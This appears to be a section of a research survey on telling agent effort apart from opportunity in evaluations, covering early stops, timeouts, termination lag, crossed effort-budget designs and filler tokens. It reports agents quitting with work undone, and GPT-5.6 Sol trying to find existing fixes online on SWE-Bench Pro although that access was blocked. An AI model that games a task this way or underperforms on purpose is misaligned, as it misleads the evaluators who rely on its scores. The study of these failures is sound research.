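An agent has to decide when to stop working. It may stop with most of the task undone, or continue long after it has succeeded or lost any real chance of success. How a run ended is therefore evidence about effort, but evaluators can use it only if they have logged more than the final score.

### Five kinds of ending

| Ending | What happened | What to log |
|---|---|---|
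| Truncated | The budget ran out while the agent was still making progress | Which limit ended the run, and the score at regular points before that |
| Stopped early | The agent ended the run with the task unfinished | The share of each limit left, the share of the task done, and the agent's closing message |
| Stopped on success | The agent finished the task and ended the run soon afterwards | The step of the first success and the last step |
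| Continued after success | The agent had a correct result and kept working | A copy of the work after every step, the kind of each later step, and whether the result stayed correct |
| Continued without hope | The agent kept working with almost no chance of success | When the score last improved, which actions the agent repeated, and its own estimates of its chances |

One run can fit two rows. For example, if an agent solves a task, breaks its own solution and then runs out of tokens, it has continued after success and its run has also been truncated.

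Hopelessness is the hardest of these to establish, because a run that failed might still have had a good chance of succeeding halfway through. An evaluator with saved copies of the work can restart the agent many times from the same point. If 20 restarts all fail, the chance of success from that point was probably below 14 percent, since a higher chance would produce 20 failures less than 5 percent of the time.

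For early stops, the basic measure is the unused allowance,

$$U = \frac{B - s}{B},$$

where $B$ is the budget and $s$ is the amount the agent spent. An agent that stops after 300 of 1,000 permitted tool calls has an unused allowance of 0.7. This figure means little by itself, because an agent that finishes a task quickly also leaves most of its budget. The evaluator has to set it beside the share of the task that the agent completed.

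### Early stops on longer tasks

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, combined these two measures. They gave five models 1,050 simulated business tasks, such as updating a set of linked documents or scheduling repairs. A simple program completed each task beforehand, and the text of its tool calls and their results determined the task's size, from up to 64K tokens for the smallest group to up to 1M for the largest. The program's run also determined the agent's budget of tool calls:

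$$B = R + \lceil 0.5A \rceil.$$

Here $R$ is the number of calls the program made, and $A$ is the number of those that carried out business operations. If the program made 1,000 calls and 600 of them were operations, the agent could make up to 1,300 calls. The limit was therefore higher for larger tasks, and only 169 of the 2,826 failed runs reached it.

Most of the other failed runs ended when the agent submitted a final answer. The table gives medians for these runs for two of the models.

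| Task size | Gemini 3.8 Flash, work done | Gemini 3.8 Flash, allowance unused | GPT-5.6 Sol, work done | GPT-5.6 Sol, allowance unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 66.7% | 18.1% | 66.7% | 8.7% |
| 256K | 25.0% | 44.7% | 45.6% | 14.5% |
| 512K | 3.2% | 90.8% | 34.2% | 25.9% |
| 1M | 1.2% | 96.1% | 17.1% | 53.9% |

The table covers only failed runs. Gemini had 41 of these on the smallest tasks and 188 on the largest, so the top row describes a few unusual runs. The trend also holds across all its runs, with the average share of work done falling from 92.3 to 21.3 percent. Across the five models, runs that stopped with less than a quarter of the work done and more than half of the allowance left rose from 0.5 percent of all runs on the smallest tasks to 36.3 percent on the largest.

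These agents stopped deliberately. When an agent submitted a final answer, the software asked it to confirm that it wanted to end the entire task, and the agent had to submit again to do so. In one documentation task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted and confirmed after completing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls.

The tasks and software allowed sustained work. Grok 4.6 completed every documentation task, and in one logistics task it arranged 256 bookings over 3,571 tool calls, recovering from 170 errors. But the instructions let agents end a task "whether complete or incomplete" as long as they reported what remained, and the models ran at roughly medium effort. Either could encourage a model to stop. Rerunning the largest tasks at high effort, without permission to leave work unfinished, would show how much these two conditions matter.

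The software around the model can also change the result. Liu and colleagues repeated 50 finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents, again at medium effort. The success rate rose from 18 to 84 percent, and the number of runs ending in a failed final answer fell from 38 to 8. Codex differed from the first setup in how the agent called its tools, in the route to the model and in how the software condensed old text, so we can't tell which change helped.

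This comparison is weaker evidence about runs that stop very early. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of between 86 and 94 percent of the separate pieces of work in finance tasks, so most of its failures there probably came near the end. Still, an evaluator using only the original software would have concluded that the model could not do most of these tasks.

### Unspent money and unspent time

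A run can use almost all of one resource and leave much of another unused. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked it to write papers good enough for a leading conference. Each run had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed Claude's papers and rejected both.

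Both agents used nearly all of their time but less than half of their $3,000, although they could check the balance at any time and were encouraged to spend it. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, and the other submitted its final draft with two hours left out of 144. They left money unspent mostly because they did less per hour than they could have afforded, not because they stopped early.

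The agents also narrowed their work early. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents misjudged time because models learn from text written by people, who take days to revise a paper. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but may not plan for that.

A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The software restarted this agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining, but its paper still had many of the same faults as the others. The rerun used a different model and different software, but it suggests that unspent money was not the main reason the first papers were weak.

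Restarting an agent in this way changes what its score means. Kirgis and colleagues quote a note on the results of PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models within a fixed time. For GPT-5.5, "the agent was manually prompted to continue each time it stopped" before the time was up. The resulting score measures what the model can do when someone keeps it working, which evaluators of dangerous abilities want to know, but it may overstate what the model would do alone. Publishing the number of prompts and the score at the first voluntary stop alongside the final score would let readers compare the two results.

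### Benchmarks where most failures are timeouts

In some evaluations, early stops are a minority of failures. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data pipeline, with a 90-minute limit. Each task had several graded parts, which gave a score between 0 and 1, and a run counted as solved at 0.95 or higher. Of the 660 unsolved runs they sorted by ending, 518 (79 percent) ran out of time, 124 (19 percent) ended because the agent stopped, and the rest ended because of software faults.

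The contrast with *SkillHorizon* comes partly from the time budgets. Liu and colleagues scaled the budget to each task, while Li and colleagues gave every task 90 minutes and deliberately made the tasks hard to finish in that time. A short budget also hides early stops. An agent that would give up after two hours counts as a timeout under a 90-minute budget, but as an early stop with 80 percent of its time unused under a ten-hour budget. The share of early stops and the amount of unused time are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different budgets.

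A timeout also doesn't mean that the agent had almost finished. The average score of timed-out runs ranged from 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model. Li and colleagues describe these agents as still actively working, but an agent can be active without making progress. Scoring each run at regular intervals would show which agents were still improving and which had stalled.

In 14 of the early stops, the agent had already scored at least 0.75. Li and colleagues call these false finishes and conclude that agents overestimate how complete their work is. However, seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left, so the task is a more likely cause than a lack of effort in each model. Most of the marks in this benchmark come from hidden tests, and an agent that has met every requirement it can see has little reason to continue. Kimi K2.6's early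 stops, which had an average score of 0.11, are more likely to reflect low effort.

An agent can be at fault even when its run is genuinely truncated. In *Agent in a Bottle*, the token budget ended 21 of 60 runs, eight of them before the agent had delivered the required file of answers. Four of those eight were runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, its reasoning mentioned watching the budget, but it then started a script to label thousands of examples, which soon used up the remaining tokens. The agent could have checked its balance at any point, so poor planning was at least as much to blame as the size of the budget.

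In other runs, the budget did limit performance. When the researchers repeated the truncated runs without the cut-off, Claude Opus 5's average score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

In an extreme case of early stopping from the same study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file with millions of items, but the tool displayed only the first 49, with a warning that there were more. The model concluded that the file had 49 items, answered those, and declared the task complete with about 99 percent of its token allowance left. The log shows that the model misread the size of the task, though the unused tokens alone could suggest that it hardly tried.

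### Working on after success

Coding agents often go on working after they have solved a task. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured this by saving the agent's changes to the code after every step. When the run was over, they put each saved version through the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never saw. If the first correct version appears at step $F$ and the run ends at step $S$, the termination lag is $S - F$ steps, and its share of the run is

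$$\frac{S-F}{S}.$$

An agent that first has a correct fix at step 30 and stops at step 50 has a lag of 20 steps, or 40 percent of the run. The table gives medians for successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to Python software.

| Model | Termination lag (steps) | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 54% |
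| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 36% |

In the settings that Cim and colleagues analysed in detail, the agents spent 48 to 63 percent of these later steps on checks such as running tests, and another 15 to 29 percent on reading code. Of the runs that reached a correct fix, 1 to 8 percent later broke it and ended in failure.

Stopping at the first correct version would have avoided those failures, but the agents could not tell which version that was. Always submitting the first edit would have lost more correct fixes than continuing did. Of the Qwen3-Coder runs on SWE-bench Verified that reached a correct fix at some point, submitting the first edit would have lost 18 percent, while continuing lost only 1 percent. For Seed-OSS, another open model, on a harder benchmark, the figures were 62 percent and 4 percent.

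The lag also covers only the part of a run in which further work cannot raise the score, not the earlier part, where the same habit of checking may have turned a wrong fix into a right one. As with checks of a correct answer on single questions, a long lag doesn't show that the agent should have stopped sooner, and it isn't a sign of low effort.

### Working on without hope

An agent can save budget by stopping a hopeless run, but only if it detects that the run is hopeless. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this as part of what they call budget awareness, the ability to estimate partway through a task how much more budget it will need and whether success is still possible. They recorded runs by five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and simulated warehouse management. They then showed each model its own run up to a given turn and asked it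 either to give a range for how much more budget it would need or to state that success was impossible.

On runs that went on to succeed, a range from $l$ to $h$ earned

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{h-l}{r}\right)$$

if it contained the true remaining cost $r$, and nothing if it didn't. If the true cost is 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A range of 300 to 900 scores zero because it misses, and a range of 200 to 2,000 scores zero because it is too wide to be useful.

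On every task, every model underestimated the cost more often than it overestimated it. Even the best model's ranges contained the true cost only about half the time, and models that solved more tasks were not reliably better at estimating. On failed runs, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

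Lin and colleagues conclude that models recognise failure too late. Some of these cases may only look late in hindsight, because a reasonable prediction of success can still turn out wrong. If each run in a group has a 60 percent chance of success at some point, predicting success for all of them is the best available guess, even though it will be wrong for every run that fails. Restarting runs from the same point, as described earlier, would show how many could no longer succeed.

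The predictions are still useful for ending runs early. Stopping each run at the first prediction that success was impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Like a budget chosen by cost per success, that trade-off may suit a company paying for an agent but not an evaluator trying to measure the most a model can do.

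However, an agent that recognises an approach has failed doesn't always stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents factual questions and a search tool that the researchers could break, making it return unrelated paragraphs. An agent could take eight actions per question. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so as not to disturb the run. Where they recorded these judgments, the agents called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time.

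The judgments had little effect on what the agents did. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7 percent of the questions and kept searching on the rest until the budget ran out. Agents could often have answered from memory. When Zhang and colleagues made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, but on its own it had answered only one of them.

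Continuing to search might have been reasonable, because the basic instructions did not mention the eight-action limit or that unanswered questions counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore added both to the instructions. The three smallest models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then answered more often, but 51 to 79 percent of their answers with the broken tool came on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Their calls to the broken tool roughly doubled, so by that measure they worked twice as hard, but the extra calls could not have helped and their success did not improve.

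Telling the agents when to stop only partly worked, even when the instructions contained the exact rule. Taking the decision away from them worked better. Once an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software allowed it only to answer. Every model then did better with the broken tool. For Claude Haiku 4.5, average success across six conditions, including one in which the tool worked throughout, rose from 50 to 60 percent.

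### Thinking in place of acting

Agents can also put their effort into the wrong kind of step. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate about 4,000 software repair runs for three habits: planning at length without acting, issuing several actions without waiting for the results, and quitting because of an untested prediction. Runs with higher ratings succeeded less often. Choosing the attempt with the lower rating improved performance by almost 30 percent and cut costs by 43 percent.

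The rating is useful for choosing between attempts, but it combines thinking too long with quitting too soon, which need opposite remedies. Measuring effort would require a separate rating for each behavior. As with long responses, task difficulty may also explain part of the link between high ratings and failure.

A larger allowance of calls helps an agent only if the agent uses it. *SkillHorizon* compares how much work was done within the reference program's number of calls and within the full budget, among runs with a failed check. On the smallest tasks, the larger allowance raised the average share of work done from 61 to 89 percent. On the largest tasks, the share rose only from 51 to 57 percent, and many of the agents had already stopped by the time they would have exceeded the reference program's number of calls.

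*Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports a similar plateau for agents that search the web. Giving a plain agent more tool calls soon stopped improving its accuracy. The paper's method, BATS, tells the agent how much of its budget remains, which the agent uses to decide whether to pursue a lead, switch to another or check its answer. With BATS, accuracy kept improving as the budget grew. The method also adds planning and checking, so knowing the budget may account for only part of the gain.

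The small models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also used more of their budget when told what it was, but their search tool was broken, so they could find nothing more. Telling an agent its budget can make it keep working, but this helps only if the extra work can improve the result.

### Explaining an early stop

When an agent stops with the task unfinished and most of its budget left, there are at least five possible explanations. Low effort is the obvious one, but each predicts something different.

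| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Low effort | The agent's messages list what remains, and it resumes and succeeds after a bare prompt to continue or at a higher effort setting |
| False belief that the work is done | The closing message describes the task as complete, and the agent resumes when it sees a list of unfinished items |
| Misjudged time | The agent's estimates of time or cost are far off, and accurate figures make it continue |
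| Concern about running out of context | Stops cluster at a certain amount of text in the context window, and the agent continues once it learns that the software will summarise old text |
| Trained brevity | Runs end after similar lengths whatever the task or budget, and a version of the model trained without length penalties goes on for longer |

Trained brevity would cause low effort, so evidence for one often supports the other. An agent with a false belief, by contrast, may be putting in all the effort it thinks the task needs. It lacks information, so a higher effort setting will help only if it leads the agent to check that belief.

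A false belief clearly explains the run that ended after 49 items, and it fits many of the false finishes. It fits the open-ended research less well, because the agents never recommended acceptance when they reviewed their own papers, and at the original deadline they listed what they would do with more time. The instructions in *SkillHorizon* required agents to report unfinished work, so their closing messages would be the first place to look for evidence of what they believed.

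Misjudging time is a plausible explanation for the research agents, since one used too much and the others too little. It is less plausible for an agent that stops with 90 percent of its tool calls left and no deadline near. Lin and colleagues found that models usually underestimate the resources they will need for the rest of a task, and an agent that expects to need few has more reason to finish.

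None of these studies directly tests whether models stop early because they are concerned about running out of context or because they were trained to be brief. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at 11 of 81 pages, before the software had summarised any of its earlier text, but this doesn't rule out concern about context, which could arise before the window fills up.

Gemini's results are more informative. In *SkillHorizon*, the largest tasks needed roughly 10 to 20 times as many business operations as the smallest, while the share of the allowance that Gemini used in a typical failed run fell from 82 percent on the smallest tasks to 4 percent on the largest. It therefore probably made about as many calls on the largest tasks as on the smallest, or fewer. A context window filling up would not explain why Gemini stopped no later on the larger tasks, but a trained habit of stopping after a certain amount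 of work would, as would an early judgment that the task was too big to finish.

Training can produce such a habit on single problems, as it did in the small model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained with a short token limit. It is not yet known whether this also happens in agents that work for hours. Developers could find out by comparing versions of a model from before and after length-penalised training.

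The evidence for low effort is suggestive. In trial runs, Claude Opus 4.8 returned its research papers within a few days without reasoning, but worked until close to the deadline with reasoning at extra-high effort. Kirgis and colleagues also changed the software between these runs, so effort may not explain the whole difference. The prompts to continue in PostTrainBench show that someone thought the agent could do more useful work, but the note doesn't give the score before and after each prompt.

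An evaluator who saved the state of a run when the agent stopped can compare these explanations by restarting groups of copies from that point. Each group gets a different message, such as a list of unfinished items, an accurate account of the time left, or a statement that the software will summarise old text. One group should get only a request to continue, because any message may restart an agent. The evaluator then counts how many copies in each group resume and how many succeed. Agents that had finished correctly should get the same messages.

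## Separating effort from opportunity

Restarting an agent from the point where it stopped helps explain that one run. To find out how much effort and opportunity each contribute to a score, an evaluator has to vary both the effort setting and the budget. A tight budget may cut off the extra work from a higher effort setting before it improves the score, and a model at low effort may never use a larger budget.

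### The crossed design

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose at least two effort levels and two hard budgets, and run the same tasks under every combination. Keep the prompt, the tools and the number of submissions the same, and don't tell the model its budget.
2. Check that the higher effort level led to more work.
3. Record whether each run ended in a truncation or a voluntary stop.
4. Ask the model to continue every run that it stopped voluntarily, whether its answer was right or wrong, within what remains of the same budget.
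5. Compare the success rates across the combinations, before and after step 4.

Let $L$ be the length at which a run would stop voluntarily if nothing cut it off. If truncated runs score zero, the success rate at effort level $e$ with an unannounced budget $B$ is

$$S(e,B) = \Pr\nolimits_e(L \le B \text{ and the answer is right}).$$

The effort level changes what the model writes. The budget changes only how much of it the model gets to write. Raising the budget from $B_1$ to $B_2$ therefore adds

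$$S(e,B_2) - S(e,B_1) = \Pr\nolimits_e(B_1 < L \le B_2 \text{ and the answer is right}).$$

This gain can't exceed the share of runs that the smaller budget truncated. If the score rises by more than that, either chance contributed or the model had some information about its budget.

The evaluator should compare runs by the condition she assigned, not by the number of tokens they used, because a model may use more tokens when it is stuck. She still needs the token counts for step 2. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of biases in seven models, sets a ceiling on thinking as the experimental condition and records the tokens used as the measured dose, as a drug trial might record how many pills each patient took.

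Experiments that vary effort and token limits separately can't show how the two combine. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what other people believe, varied the effort setting on OpenAI's closed models and hard token limits on open ones. In one comparison, the score fell from 0.838 at the lowest effort level to 0.693 at the highest. The best token limit was 1,000 for one open model and 2,000 for a larger one on the same test. Varying both together on one model would show whether the best limit depends on the effort level.

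Some models don't offer both controls. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it reasons and doesn't accept a separate reasoning budget. An evaluator can still cap the whole response, but the reasoning and the answer then share one token limit.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator tests a model at two effort levels, with budgets of 20,000 and 200,000 tokens. The numbers are invented.

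| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 40% succeed, 2% truncated | 41% succeed, none truncated |
| High effort | 44% succeed, 38% truncated | 61% succeed, 3% truncated |

Raising the effort adds 4 points with the small budget and 20 with the large one. The 16-point difference is the interaction, which measures how much more raising the effort helps when the budget is large.

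Because of the interaction, the evaluator can't divide the total gain of 21 points between effort and opportunity without the split depending on which she raises first. Raising the effort adds 4 points if she does it before raising the budget and 20 if she does it after. The budget increase adds the remaining 17 points in the first case and 1 in the second.

Each combination supports a different conclusion:

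- **Low effort, small budget.** The 40 percent is a lower bound on what the model can do. Nearly all the failures are voluntary stops, so a lack of tokens caused few of them.
- **Low effort, large budget.** Ten times the budget added one point, so more room alone does almost nothing for this model at this setting. An evaluator who tested only at low effort might take the flat result for the limit of the model's ability.
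- **High effort, small budget.** The 44 percent is also a lower bound, and a loose one, because the budget ended 38 percent of the runs. An evaluator who tested only with this budget might conclude that effort hardly matters.
- **High effort, large budget.** The 61 percent is the best estimate of the four. Only 3 percent of the runs ran out of tokens, so a still larger budget could add at most 3 points at this setting.

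The larger budget let another 35 percent of the high-effort runs finish. These runs produced the extra 17 points, so about half of them succeeded. Among the high-effort runs that finished within the small budget, 44 out of 62, or 71 percent, succeeded. A lower success rate among the longer runs is to be expected if harder tasks take longer.

In a real experiment with 100 independent runs in each of the four combinations, the margin of error on the 16-point interaction would be about 19 points either way, so the result could easily be chance. If the model doesn't know its budget, the evaluator can reduce the margin without extra runs by using only the large budget and counting the successes that came after the small budget would have run out. The interaction is then the percentage of runs with these late successes at high effort (17%) minus the percentage at low effort (1%). With 100 runs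 at each effort level, the margin falls to about 8 points.

### What remains a possible lack of ability

At high effort with the large budget, 36 percent of the runs ended when the model stopped with a wrong answer. Step 4 tests whether it could have done more. Suppose the evaluator asks the model to continue every run it chose to stop, and it corrects 6 of every 36 wrong answers but changes 2 of every 61 right answers to wrong ones. The success rate then rises from 61 to 65 percent. Suppose also that at low effort with the large budget, it corrects 11 of every 59 wrong answers and changes 2 of every 41 right answers to wrong ones, which raises the rate from 41 to 50 percent.

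The second gain is larger, which is consistent with the model leaving more undone at low effort. But a request to continue also gives the model another opportunity to answer, even if it adds no tokens. The evaluator therefore needs the comparison with fresh attempts described earlier before she attributes either gain to effort.

The remaining failures may reflect a lack of ability, but the success rate alone can't show this. A model that scores 61 percent may solve the same 61 tasks out of 100 every time, or it may have a 61 percent chance of solving each task. Repeating each task ten times distinguishes these cases. A model with a 61 percent chance of solving a task would fail all ten attempts less than once in 10,000 times. Tasks that the model fails on every attempt, at high effort and with few truncations, are the most likely to be beyond its ability.

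Even for those tasks, the evaluator should check that the model's output was directed at the task, and try a higher effort level if there is one. She should also vary the opportunities that the experiment held fixed, such as tools. A model that can't see a diagram will fail a question about it at any effort level or token budget.

### Budget and effort as background conditions

Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability doesn't help separate effort from opportunity. It requires only that a model reliably succeed, when it tries, under some set of background conditions, and the token limit and the effort setting are both background conditions. If the model reliably solves a task at high effort with the large budget, it has the ability, but the definition doesn't explain why it failed under the other three combinations of effort and budget.

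This is a good reason not to base the distinction on the concept of ability. However, an unannounced hard budget doesn't change the text before the cut-off, while an effort setting can change it from the first token. An evaluator who controls the sampling can test this by fixing the random draws. If she then changes only the budget, the two runs should be identical up to the smaller limit. They will usually diverge if she changes the effort level instead.

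Low effort and a small budget also need different remedies. In the invented example, a larger budget helps the high-effort runs but barely helps the low-effort ones. An evaluator who treats both settings simply as experimental conditions can find the best combination by trying many, but she won't know which setting to change when a model fails.

### Tokens as a source of computing power

A more serious difficulty is that tokens extend what a model can compute. A given network does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each new token. DeepSeek V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters at a time, does about 74 billion operations whether the token is a full stop or the key step of a proof. If the model can't do a task within a certain number of tokens, a larger budget may seem more like giving it a new ability than giving it the opportunity to use one it already had.

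The theoretical paper *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes this precise for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Without written steps, a transformer's depth (its number of layers) limits how many calculations it can do in sequence. If it writes $T$ intermediate tokens, the limit rises to about $T$.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results on how much expressive power a transformer gains from writing different amounts of text. In the table, $n$ is the length of the problem, and the network stores its numbers with a precision that grows slowly with $n$.

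| Tokens written before the answer | What an idealised transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about $\log n$ | Only problems in a class called TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | At most the problems that a computer can solve in about $n^2$ steps |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of $n$ |
| No limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

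TC⁰ contains the problems, including addition and multiplication, that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length using simple logic and majority votes. Researchers believe it excludes many tasks that seem to require one step after another, such as working out the final order of a row of cups after a long series of swaps, but this was still unproved when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026.

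These results partly support the objection. On some problems, no network of that kind could produce the answer within a tight token budget. But the results describe how the required length grows with problem size, not whether 20,000 tokens are enough for a particular problem. They also concern what some network could compute, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which proved several of them, cautions that a network able to express a solution may still not learn to use the steps effectively.

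Changing a model's token budget does not change its trained network, and models with the same budget can still differ in ability. Similarly, someone who can multiply six-digit numbers only on paper has learned to multiply, and taking away the paper removes an opportunity to use that skill. It makes sense to report an ability together with its budget, such as "solves these tasks within 200,000 tokens", because saying only that a model "can" or "cannot" solve them omits a condition that may determine the result.

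### Tokens that contain no reasoning

Extra tokens can help even when they contain no reasoning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to read a list of digit strings and decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The models failed on longer lists when they had to answer immediately, even with five times as much training. They reached 100 percent accuracy when a row of dots separated the question from the answer, and 94 percent with dots on a second puzzle.

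The dots gave the network more places to calculate. It could check a different pair of strings at each dot and combine the results at the end. It learned to do this only after training on worked solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots on ordinary question sets.

Newer models do answer more accurately with filler, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) made two open models answer immediately, with or without filler such as dots or counting between the question and the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at filler lengths that worked well.

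| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Give the last letter of the capital of an Indian state | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Filler dots placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because these models process text in order, so their processing of the dots could not use the question. Brauer and colleagues also showed that the model did part of the calculation while processing the dots. When they took the network's internal record of the dots from one question and put it into a run on another, the answer to the first question became much more likely, and on one task the model gave it outright in 13 percent of cases.

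Some of the benefit of longer reasoning may therefore come from extra computation, whatever the text contains. When the experimenter supplies the dots, the gain comes from opportunity, because the model did nothing to get the extra computation. The gain is harder to classify when the model writes the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words, and it produced its own filler in 71 percent of attempts. In those attempts, writing 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7 to 45.8 percent. This would count as effort if effort were measured in tokens, although the text shows no work on the problem.

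Filler can't explain most of what long reasoning achieves, though. Dots don't carry intermediate results forward as readable text, so the network's depth still limits how many calculations it can do in sequence. Pfau and colleagues point out that even with a very large number of dots, a transformer stays within TC⁰. In the newer models, the gains from filler also level off and then shrink as the filler gets longer.

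In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), gpt-oss-20b played a game in which it gathered evidence and then drew a conclusion. At high effort it used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on each round of gathering and 2,000 to 5,000 on each conclusion. The extra reasoning cut its losses by 3.0 percentage points in gathering and 10.9 in concluding. This suggests that computation alone didn't produce the benefit, since the phase with more tokens gained less. The comparison isn't decisive, because there may have been less to improve in gathering.

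An evaluator with an open model can measure the effect of computation alone by adding a third condition, which replaces the reasoning with the same number of filler tokens before the model answers. Any gain over an immediate answer comes from the extra tokens themselves, and any further gain with the real reasoning depends on what the model wrote.

### When the model knows its budget

The crossed design assumes that the budget doesn't change how the model works. That assumption can fail when the model is told its budget, as it did for the search agents that made more calls when told they had more. Announcing the budget can change both how much effort the model puts in and when the run ends. In the formula for the success rate, the probability then depends on $B$ as well as on $e$, so the evaluator can't calculate the small-budget score from the large-budget runs.

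A model may also use more tokens when its limit is raised, and the reason can be hard to determine. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that in a guessing game between models, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens thinking in a single call and often reached its 64,000-token output limit before completing an answer. It also reports that raising the cap didn't help, because the thinking expanded to fill it. The higher cap may have increased the model's effort, or the model may have needed far more tokens than any of the caps allowed, so that each cap only cut its work short. Comparing the lengths of runs under several caps would show which, since a model that ignores the cap should write the same text until the smaller cap cuts it off.

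The study avoided the problem by running Gemini at medium effort, where it beat two other models running at high effort. That was a sensible way to get answers, but the study did not test Gemini at high effort with enough room.

To separate the two roles of a budget, an evaluator can vary the announced figure and the enforced limit independently:

| | Small limit enforced | Large limit enforced |
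|---|---|---|
| Model told to aim for a small budget | The ordinary small-budget test | Shows how the announcement changes the work |
| Model told to aim for a large budget | Shows what the cut-off costs a model that planned for more | The ordinary large-budget test |

The enforced limit is the same in the top-right and bottom-right conditions, so if a model does worse in the top right, the announcement made it do less useful work. *Agent in a Bottle* used the top-right condition when it repeated its truncated runs without the cut-off. In the bottom-left condition, the evaluator would be telling the model something false if she presented the large figure as its limit. She can avoid this by presenting the figure as a target in every condition.

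Opportunity affects effort, but the two are distinct. A student who learns that an exam has been extended by an hour may check her answers more carefully, and the extra time and the checking are separate causes of her better mark. Because a model may also work differently when told its budget, an evaluator who announces the budget has to measure how the work changed before attributing a gain to the extra compute.

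### Whether a model can try harder

The most fundamental objection is that there may be no separate act of trying harder. Training determines how a model distributes its reasoning, and Hu and Wang suggest that the effort setting only caps that reasoning. On this view, a long response is just the network's output for that input, and calling it effort adds nothing to the description.

Chance also affects the length of a model's reasoning more than one would expect if length reflected a decision to work. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) looks at the first word of a model's reasoning on school mathematics problems, which is usually "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Reasoning that begins with "Okay" or "Alright" is substantially longer. The difference remains when the experimenters force the model to begin with a given word on every question, so the word itself affects the length. Two runs on the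 same problem can therefore differ greatly in length because the model happened to sample different first words.

The best reply doesn't need a separate act. It defines effort as the share of the permitted resources that a model puts to the task,

$$E = \frac{r}{B},$$

where $r$ is the amount it spends on the task and $B$ is the limit. The evaluator then looks at how $E$ changes with the difficulty of the task or with what depends on the answer, while the limits stay fixed. Suppose a model may use 100,000 tokens. It spends 20,000 on a calculation described as practice and 35,000 on the same calculation when someone will act on the result. Its opportunity hasn't changed, but its effort has risen from 20 to 35 percent.

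Training may well have fixed the rule that produces this difference, but a fixed rule can still produce different amounts of work in different situations, just as a thermostat's fixed rule varies the heating with the weather. The evaluator cares whether the amount of work varies with the situation in a way she can predict and change. The random first word adds noise to that relation, which she can reduce by averaging over many runs.

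Shares of a token budget are comparable only when the limits are equal. A model that uses 20,000 tokens has a share of 20 percent under a 100,000-token limit but 2 percent under a 1,000,000-token limit, for the same work. The tokens also count as effort only if the model directs them at the task, because a model that isn't trying to succeed can still use many tokens.

Sun and colleagues blocked access to existing fixes for the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1 percent of tasks at low effort and 68.2 percent at extra-high. Those attempts directed work away from solving the tasks and could not succeed, but they would still raise $r$ if the evaluator counted every token.

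Other changes at higher effort look more like trying harder. On the same tasks, all eight models checked their work more often. On a set of command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest tested levels, its average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3. The model's behavior changes as well as its running time, which is hard to reconcile with a setting that acts only as a cap.

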